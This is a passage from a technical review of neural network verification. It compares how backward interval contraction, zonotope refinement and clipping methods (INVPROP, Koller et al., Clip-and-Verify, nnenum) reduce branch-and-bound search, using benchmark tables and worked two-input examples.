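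The gain was only five certificates on 200 MNIST images, compared with 47 for vegas. The networks and perturbations differ, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the difference is probably mainly due to the stronger baseline. vegas started from DeepPoly bounds with no search, while α,β-CROWN could already optimise its bounds and split the difficult cases. A strong verifier may already produce many of the certificates that a backward pass adds to a weak one.

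### Larger gains outside robustness

INVPROP's most impressive results are on a different task, enclosing all the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. In one experiment, a neural network controls a simple moving object, and the goal is to find the positions and speeds from which the object will hit an obstacle ten steps later. INVPROP's enclosure had 1.46 times the volume of the true set. The enclosure from ReBreach-LP, the best earlier method available, had about 4,000 times the true volume and took more than twice as long to compute.

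This task differs from robustness certification in two ways that favour the backward pass. First, the input box covers almost the whole range of possible states, so forward bounds give little information, while the obstacle is small, so the output condition excludes almost everything. Second, there are only two inputs, so each can account for a large share of a linear bound's width. In a second control experiment, on a drone model with six state variables, INVPROP's enclosure was 257 times smaller than the better of two ReBreach-LP results.

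INVPROP also did fairly well at enclosing the inputs that a small classifier confidently accepts as familiar. Its enclosure had 4.39 times the volume of the true set, or 1.14 times after the two-dimensional input space was split into four parts. These ratios don't measure how many more images a verifier can certify.

Newer methods have replaced INVPROP in both areas. For robustness, α,β-CROWN adopted INVPROP in 2023, but re-optimising the bounds of all hidden neurons in every case of a search takes too long. Zhou and colleagues explain that implementations therefore usually computed these bounds once and kept them fixed. Their clipping methods update the bounds with much less computation.

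In control, Albool and Shoukry point out that INVPROP, unlike their own BernBRS, works only for ReLU networks and computes only an outer enclosure. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) combine forward and backward analysis, aiming to prove that nonlinear systems with neural controllers reach a goal and avoid unsafe states. This problem again has few inputs and restrictive output sets.

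### Carrying the unsafe set back through a zonotope

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, use zonotopes instead of linear bounds. A zonotope is a set of points of the form

c + g₁β₁ + … + gₙβₙ,

where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors called generators, and each factor β can take any value in [−1, 1]. An input box is a simple zonotope with one factor per input.

An affine layer changes the centre and the generators but not the factors. A nonlinear layer replaces each activation with a line and adds a new factor for the approximation error. The input's factors therefore still appear in the output's description. The paper takes its title from the image of the input set and the output set as two shadows of the same high-dimensional cube. Any condition on the output is also a condition on the cube, and therefore on the inputs.

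Take two inputs with factors β₁ and β₂ and a first output

y₁ = 1 + ½β₁ − ½β₂.

If outputs with y₁ ≥ 1.5 are unsafe, every unsafe input must satisfy β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. Since β₁ and β₂ both lie in [−1, 1], β₁ must be at least 0 and β₂ at most 0, which leaves a quarter of the input box.

In this example from the paper, y₁ depends on a single affine row and a stable ReLU, so plain two-way propagation would give the same result. Zonotopes have an advantage in deeper networks because terms in the same factor can cancel.

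If the output also contains error factors, the method assumes that they take the values most favourable to a violation. It then computes a new output zonotope for the smaller input set. Smaller input intervals usually reduce the approximation errors, so the next condition can remove more inputs. In one illustrated case, the first output set overlaps the unsafe set, but four refinements remove the overlap and prove the property without splitting.

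The shortfall condition applies here too. Let s be the shortfall of the zonotope's margin bound, and let gₖ now be the coefficient of βₖ in the margin. Each factor's interval has width 2, so it narrows only if s < 2|gₖ|. In the example, s is 0.5 and 2|gₖ| is 1 for both factors, so both intervals narrow.

How easily the refinement starts therefore depends on the number of inputs that share the width of the bound, not the number of neurons in the last hidden layer. With five inputs, each accounts for at most 20% of the width on average. For a colour image, the average share is at most 0.03%, so the refinement should be much harder to start.

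### The effect of zonotope refinement

Koller and colleagues ran their verifier with and without this refinement on eight benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2024. Both versions use the same zonotopes and split undecided problems, but the version with refinement also applies eight rounds of it after each split. Each cell in the table gives the number without refinement, then the number with it. The last two columns are averages over the problems both versions solved.

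| Benchmark | Proofs | Counterexamples | Subproblems | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 138 / 138 | 47 / 47 | 1,611 / 652 | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| safenlp (sentence classification) | 298 / 311 | 575 / 652 | 4,402 / 1,529 | 1.6 / 0.3 |
| dist-shift (detecting changed data) | 63 / 63 | 8 / 8 | 64.8 / 6.4 | 0.6 / 0.2 |
| cora (images) | 18 / 18 | 54 / 128 | 3.5 / 1 | 4.9 / 0.1 |
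| metaroom (images) | 90 / 90 | 3 / 7 | 18.8 / 18.5 | 7.6 / 1.1 |
| collins-rul-cnn (maintenance) | 30 / 30 | 32 / 32 | 3.5 / 1.5 | 8.6 / 0.1 |
| linearizenn (aircraft taxiing) | 59 / 59 | 1 / 1 | 38.0 / 31.5 | 0.4 / 0.7 |
| tllverifybench (lattice networks) | 15 / 15 | 17 / 17 | 117.6 / 110.8 | 18.7 / 36.1 |

Refinement raised the number of proofs from 711 to 724, with all 13 additional proofs coming from one benchmark, and the number of counterexamples from 737 to 892. The refined set concentrates the search on inputs that might be unsafe, which helps find real violations but does not certify anything. On the two image benchmarks, refinement added 78 counterexamples and no proofs, as expected from the shortfall condition.

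The backward information saved a lot of splitting on some benchmarks. On acasxu, whose networks have five inputs, it cut the average number of subproblems by 60%. Each step took longer, so the average time still rose slightly, but the longest run fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. On tllverifybench, refinement saved few splits and nearly doubled the running time. Koller and colleagues note that the average time rose on three benchmarks, all with five inputs or fewer. Splitting the inputs is already efficient on such problems, so there is less time to save even where contraction works well.

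Both versions use the same set representation, so the differences can be attributed to the backward information. But the additional proofs don't show that a single refined bound certifies more than repeated splitting could, because both versions can keep splitting and the refined one may just have finished more proofs within the time limit.

The refinement also accounts for only a small part of the difference between verifiers. On the same eight benchmarks, α,β-CROWN proved 842 properties, 118 more than the refined zonotope method. Most of this gap comes from safenlp, where α,β-CROWN proved 421 properties and the zonotope method proved 311. Koller and colleagues used a laptop, whereas the competition used servers. The comparison is with the 2024 version of α,β-CROWN, which is no longer the latest.

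After transferring the output condition to the factors, the verifier has to find a smaller interval for each factor. Another test compared doing this exactly with linear programming and approximately with ordinary interval contraction. Both versions proved every property on 45 acasxu problems. The exact version averaged 277.0 subproblems and 823 seconds, while the approximate version averaged 277.6 subproblems and 1.0 second.

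Contraction lost almost nothing here because the zonotope had already accounted for most of the dependencies. For a single linear condition, contraction gives the tightest possible intervals, so it can lose precision only when conditions are combined, such as those from several splits. Interval contraction can therefore be a very efficient last step once a richer representation has turned the output condition into a linear condition on the inputs.

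## Experiments with contraction inside branch and bound

Contraction needs a constraint that the forward pass has not used, and every split in branch and bound adds one. Zhou and colleagues built contraction into the search of α,β-CROWN and called the result Clip-and-Verify. It was part of the α,β-CROWN version that won VNN-COMP in 2025. Their experiments include runs with and without contraction on the same linear bounds, so they are the best evidence so far on what contraction adds to a leading verifier.

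### Relaxed clipping as an interval contractor

As in the earlier examples, linear bound propagation rewrites the output condition as a linear condition on the inputs,

a·x + c ≤ 0,

where a·x + c is a linear lower bound on the margin. A verifier normally computes the minimum of this bound and then discards the bound itself. Relaxed clipping keeps it and uses it to shrink the input box.

Let input j have centre μⱼ and radius rⱼ. If aᵢ is positive, the new upper limit on input i is

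xᵢ ≤ (−c − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (aⱼμⱼ − |aⱼ|rⱼ)) / aᵢ,

and if aᵢ is negative, the same expression is a lower limit. The sum is the smallest value that the other terms can add up to, so this is exactly the backward rule for an affine row, with the linear bound in place of a row of weights. The shortfall condition carries over as well. If the minimum of the linear bound is −s, input i narrows only if s is smaller than its swing, 2|aᵢ|rᵢ.

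After clipping, the verifier keeps the linear bounds on the hidden neurons and recomputes their minima and maxima over the smaller box, instead of repeating the whole bound propagation. Zhou and colleagues report that this update takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem on a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, compared with 10 seconds for a full one.

Splitting on a hidden neuron z gives a condition of the same form. If z ≤ 0, the linear lower bound on z cannot be positive, and if z ≥ 0, the linear upper bound cannot be negative.

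### A two-input example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their methods on the network

f(x) = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7,

where x₁ lies in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1]. The aim is to prove that f is never negative. The forward intervals are [−2, 22] for z₁ and [−13, 5] for z₂, so forward IBP gives f ≥ −5. Linear bound propagation, with a slope of 1 for the line below the first ReLU, gives −19/6, or about −3.17.

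Both kinds of contraction can use the assumption f ≤ 0, but they get different results:

- The linear bound on f is (78 − 7x₁ − 121x₂)/18. If it is at most 0, x₂ has to be at least 64/121, or about 0.53.
- Layer-by-layer interval contraction gives only x₂ ≥ 0 in the first round. Further rounds raise this limit towards 1/3.

The best possible limit is 5/7, or about 0.71. Both calculations use the same contractor, and the linear bound makes it more effective.

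Splitting on the first neuron gives the case z₁ ≤ 0. The lower end of z₁ is −2, so the slack is 2. The swings of the two inputs are 3 and 21, so both inputs narrow, to x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 5/7. Over this smaller box, z₂ is at most −19/7, so the second ReLU always outputs 0, and plain interval arithmetic is enough to prove that f cannot be negative. Without clipping, the interval bound in this case would still be −5.

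Zhou and colleagues get a bound of −2 after relaxed clipping and count the case as unproved, but only because they keep the slope of 1 for the first ReLU. A slope of 0 gives a bound of 0.

In the other case, z₁ ≥ 0, the slack of 22 is larger than both swings, so contraction does nothing. No sound method could prove this case, because it contains the input (2, 1), where f is −1.

### Complete clipping

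Unlike relaxed clipping, complete clipping keeps the condition itself and uses it to bound each hidden neuron directly.

Suppose the aim is an upper bound on z₂ in the case z₁ ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the term −βz₁ is never negative, so

z₂ ≤ z₂ − βz₁ = (5 − β)x₁ + (7β − 1)x₂ − 7 − 6β.

INVPROP uses the same method for output conditions. The right-hand side is linear in the inputs, so its maximum over the box is at a corner. At β = 0, this maximum is 5, the original bound. It falls with slope −22 (printed as −24 in the paper) until β = 1/7, falls with slope −1 until β = 5, and then rises with slope 2. The best bound is −3, at β = 5. This is the exact maximum of z₂ under the condition, whereas relaxed clipping gave about −2.71.

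In general, the minimum of a·x + c over the box, subject to g·x + h ≤ 0, equals the maximum over β ≥ 0 of

(a + βg)·μ − Σⱼ |aⱼ + βgⱼ| rⱼ + c + βh.

A linear programme with n variables thus becomes a problem with a single variable. The function is concave and piecewise linear, with breakpoints where some aⱼ + βgⱼ is zero. The verifier sorts these breakpoints and finds the one where the slope changes from positive to negative. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the continuous knapsack problem of filling a bag with the most valuable mix of divisible goods, which is solved by taking the goods in decreasing order of value per unit of weight.

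Complete clipping can tighten a neuron's bounds using a condition that doesn't narrow the range of any single input. An example is 100 inputs in [−1, 1] with the condition that their average is at most 0. The average can rise by 1 from its minimum before it violates the condition, but changing one input moves it by at most 0.02, so relaxed clipping leaves the box unchanged. A hidden neuron that computes the same average has an upper bound of 1 over this box, which complete clipping lowers to 0.

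Complete clipping is therefore linear reasoning and not interval contraction, so its results say little about what intervals can do.

### Why splits make contraction easier

Splitting an input's interval in half raises the minimum of a given linear bound by half the input's swing in one of the two halves. The shortfall in that half falls by the same amount.

Suppose a linear bound has five inputs with a swing of 1 each and a shortfall of 1.3, so no input narrows. Splitting one input reduces the shortfall to 0.8 in one half, so each of the other four inputs loses a fifth of its interval there. In the other half, the shortfall under the old linear bound is still 1.3, but rerunning bound propagation on the smaller box usually tightens the relaxation, which can reduce the shortfall there too.

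The order of the steps therefore matters. In the example, clipping before the split would have no effect. Zhou and colleagues tested a version that splits first and then clips each half using the linear bound from the undivided box. This version needed fewer subproblems than clipping before the split on all three benchmarks in the table below.

Each split on a hidden neuron adds a linear condition that the inputs must satisfy. After ten splits there are ten conditions, and if clipping shows that they contradict one another, the case is settled without another bound propagation. Contraction can also make other neurons stable, as it did with the second ReLU in the example. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so making one stable halves the worst-case number remaining. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes bound tightening after a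 split as a standard way to limit the growth of the search.

### Results with input splitting

The first experiments use three benchmarks on which α,β-CROWN splits the input box. ACAS Xu is the five-input aircraft benchmark from the zonotope experiments. lsnc concerns the stability of neural controllers and has six inputs. nn4sys contains networks with 1 to 308 inputs for tasks such as database indexing. The complete clipping column also includes relaxed clipping.

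| Benchmark | Measure | No clipping | Relaxed | Relaxed, after the split | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Subproblems (millions) | 7.15 | 3.12 | 2.56 | 1.53 |
| | Seconds | 281 | 151 | 150 | 169 |
| | Properties proved | 138 | 139 | 139 | 139 |
| lsnc | Subproblems (millions) | 142.3 | 92.4 | 66.4 | 5.3 |
| | Seconds | 115 | 99 | 98 | 84 |
| | Properties proved | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
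| nn4sys | Subproblems (millions) | 4.44 | 2.69 | 2.30 | 2.14 |
| | Seconds | 1,581 | 1,194 | 1,166 | 2,846 |
| | Properties proved | 194 | 194 | 194 | 194 |

Relaxed clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 35% to 56%, but it increased the number of proofs only from 372 to 373. Since the linear bounds and the search are otherwise the same, we can attribute the reduction to interval contraction with the output condition.

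A breakdown by Zhou and colleagues shows that the ACAS Xu totals depend heavily on two difficult instances. Each cell gives the number of subproblems and the time.

| ACAS Xu instances | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier instances (average) | 12,615 in 1.03 s | 6,759 in 1.01 s | 6,350 in 1.10 s |
| Instance 73 | 5,474,527 in 19.2 s | 291,855 in 2.7 s | 112,431 in 3.6 s |
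| Instance 65 | timed out | 1,876,495 in 9.2 s | 531,381 in 6.9 s |

Without clipping, instance 73 accounts for about three quarters of all subproblems. Instance 65 is the additional instance proved, and its subproblems seem to count only in the totals with clipping. If we exclude instance 65, relaxed clipping reduces the number of subproblems by about 83% rather than 56%.

Clipping probably saved less time than the totals suggest. The breakdown implies that the 138 proofs without clipping took about 160 seconds, so the reported 281 seconds seem to include the two minutes spent on instance 65 before it timed out. On the instances that every version solved, relaxed clipping took about 142 seconds and complete clipping about 162, so only relaxed clipping saved any time. Most of the benefit came on the hard instances. On the easier ones, contraction halved the number of subproblems but did not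 make the verifier noticeably faster.

Complete clipping saves time only if it removes enough subproblems to make up for the extra time it spends on each one. On lsnc, each subproblem took about 20 times as long as without clipping, but there were 27 times fewer. On nn4sys, each took nearly four times as long and the number only halved, so complete clipping was slower than no clipping. Relaxed clipping is less likely to cause a slowdown, because it increased the time per subproblem by only about a quarter to a third on these two benchmarks.

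A further test on lsnc varied the share of hidden neurons that received complete clipping. The search took 18.1 million subproblems and 13.4 seconds when none received it, 3.1 million and 9.7 seconds when half did, and 1.7 million and 8.7 seconds when five sixths did.

Clipping brought the largest practical gains in proving that a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable. The drone has six state variables, and the proof must cover a large range of states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping finished one version of the task in 58 hours, and complete clipping finished it in 22. On a version with a larger region of states, only complete clipping succeeded, after 29 hours.

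All these tasks have few inputs or are small enough for input splitting to work, which favours contraction. Zhou and colleagues also report only runs that start from linear bounds, not IBP bounds. With IBP, contraction would have more looseness to remove, but the shortfall would also be larger and contraction would start less often. The reduction in subproblems could therefore be larger or smaller than with linear bounds.

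### Results on image classifiers

On image classifiers, α,β-CROWN splits on hidden neurons instead of inputs, so the clipping conditions come from the splits and not from the negated property (the assumption that the image is misclassified). Any gain is therefore evidence that passing split conditions back to the inputs and the other neurons helps, but little evidence about whether passing back the negated property does.

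Zhou and colleagues added clipping to three versions of the verifier. One uses β-CROWN alone, one adds linear inequalities from a mixed-integer solver, and one adds inequalities from BICCOS, which derives them from cases the search has already settled. The table gives the percentage of properties proved with β-CROWN alone and with BICCOS. The second column is an upper limit on the percentage any verifier could prove.

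| Problems | Upper limit | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 76.5 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 50.0 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 65.0 | 47.0 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 |
| oval22 | 96.7 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.0 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 65.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 78.5 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 72.0 |

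The first three rows are from a set of seven fairly small networks, each tested on 200 images. Across all seven, clipping raised the number of certificates from 716 to 731 with β-CROWN, but only from 775 to 779 with BICCOS. On these networks, BICCOS, the stronger verifier, already found most of the certificates that clipping could add. The larger networks do not follow this pattern. On CIFAR-100, clipping added 7 certificates to β-CROWN and 10 to BICCOS, out of 200 problems.

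Clipping reduced the search much more than it increased the number of certificates. On CIFAR-100 with β-CROWN, the average number of subproblems per certified image fell from 1,536 to 153, and the average time from 8.2 to 6.6 seconds. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, clipping certified no additional images but reduced the average time from 5.3 to 1.4 seconds. On TinyImageNet, clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 831 to 188, but the average time rose from 8.7 to 9.5 seconds, perhaps partly because the additional images it certified were harder.

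Most of the gain on images probably comes from complete clipping, because a single linear condition rarely narrows any pixel's interval. Zhou and colleagues note that relaxed clipping can become less effective in high dimensions. They did not test relaxed clipping alone on images, so the experiment cannot confirm that complete clipping produces most of the gain.

Complete clipping is too slow to apply to every neuron, so the verifier scores the unstable neurons by how much a tighter interval would improve the final bound and clips only the few with the highest scores in each layer. On another of the small CIFAR-10 networks, clipping 20 neurons per layer raised the number of certified images from 84 to 86 with almost no change in the average time. Clipping all unstable neurons cut the number of subproblems by more than half compared with clipping 20, but it doubled the average time, and the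 verifier timed out on one image.

### Contraction after splits in nnenum

An older verifier, nnenum, provides a second test of contraction after splits. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes how nnenum tracks the exact set of reachable values through a network, splitting the set in two whenever the input of a ReLU can be either positive or negative.

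nnenum can solve linear programmes over the exact set to find out whether it needs to split on a neuron. This is slow, so it first computes bounds from a zonotope that contains the exact set. If these bounds show that the neuron is stable, it does not need to solve a linear programme. However, a zonotope cannot represent the condition that a split adds, so it becomes much larger than the exact set as splits accumulate, and its bounds become less useful.

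Bak and colleagues addressed this by shrinking the input box of the zonotope after each split. They compared two ways of doing so:

- The simple version contracts the box with the newest condition only. This is the same calculation as relaxed clipping.
- The other version uses linear programming to find the smallest box that satisfies all the conditions so far. It has to solve two linear programmes per input, which makes ten for each split on ACAS Xu.

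The simple version was the fastest overall on 180 ACAS Xu problems, even though its boxes can be larger. This agrees with Koller and colleagues' finding that exact linear programming adds very little to interval contraction once a zonotope has accounted for the dependencies.

Before contraction and one other improvement, nnenum solved about 145 of the 180 problems within ten minutes each. The final version solved all of them, but it also ran on 12 processor threads. Contraction has a more limited role here than in Clip-and-Verify. nnenum explores the same cases with or without it, so contraction can only reduce the time per case, and it produces more certificates only when the search would otherwise run out of time.

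### Competition results

The competition results cannot show how much contraction contributes, because α,β-CROWN had already won four times without Clip-and-Verify. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, the team describes the core techniques of its winning 2026 entry as optimised linear bounds, splitting and cutting planes, and does not mention clipping.

The other entries show no clear relationship between contraction and success either. Vibecheck came second in 2026, with 1,947 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Its developers list linear bounds, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and a fast branch-and-bound solver among its methods, but no contraction of the input box. CORA, which uses the zonotope refinement of Koller and colleagues, came sixth with 878 proofs. These tools differ in so many other ways that the ranking is weak evidence about any single technique.

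Agate, which combines forward IBP with input splitting, is the entry most relevant to plain intervals. A late bug made its counterexamples invalid, which contributed to its 955 incorrect results and score of zero. Adding interval contraction to such a verifier and running both versions on the same problems would directly test what the backward step adds when the bounds are intervals and the search can split inputs.
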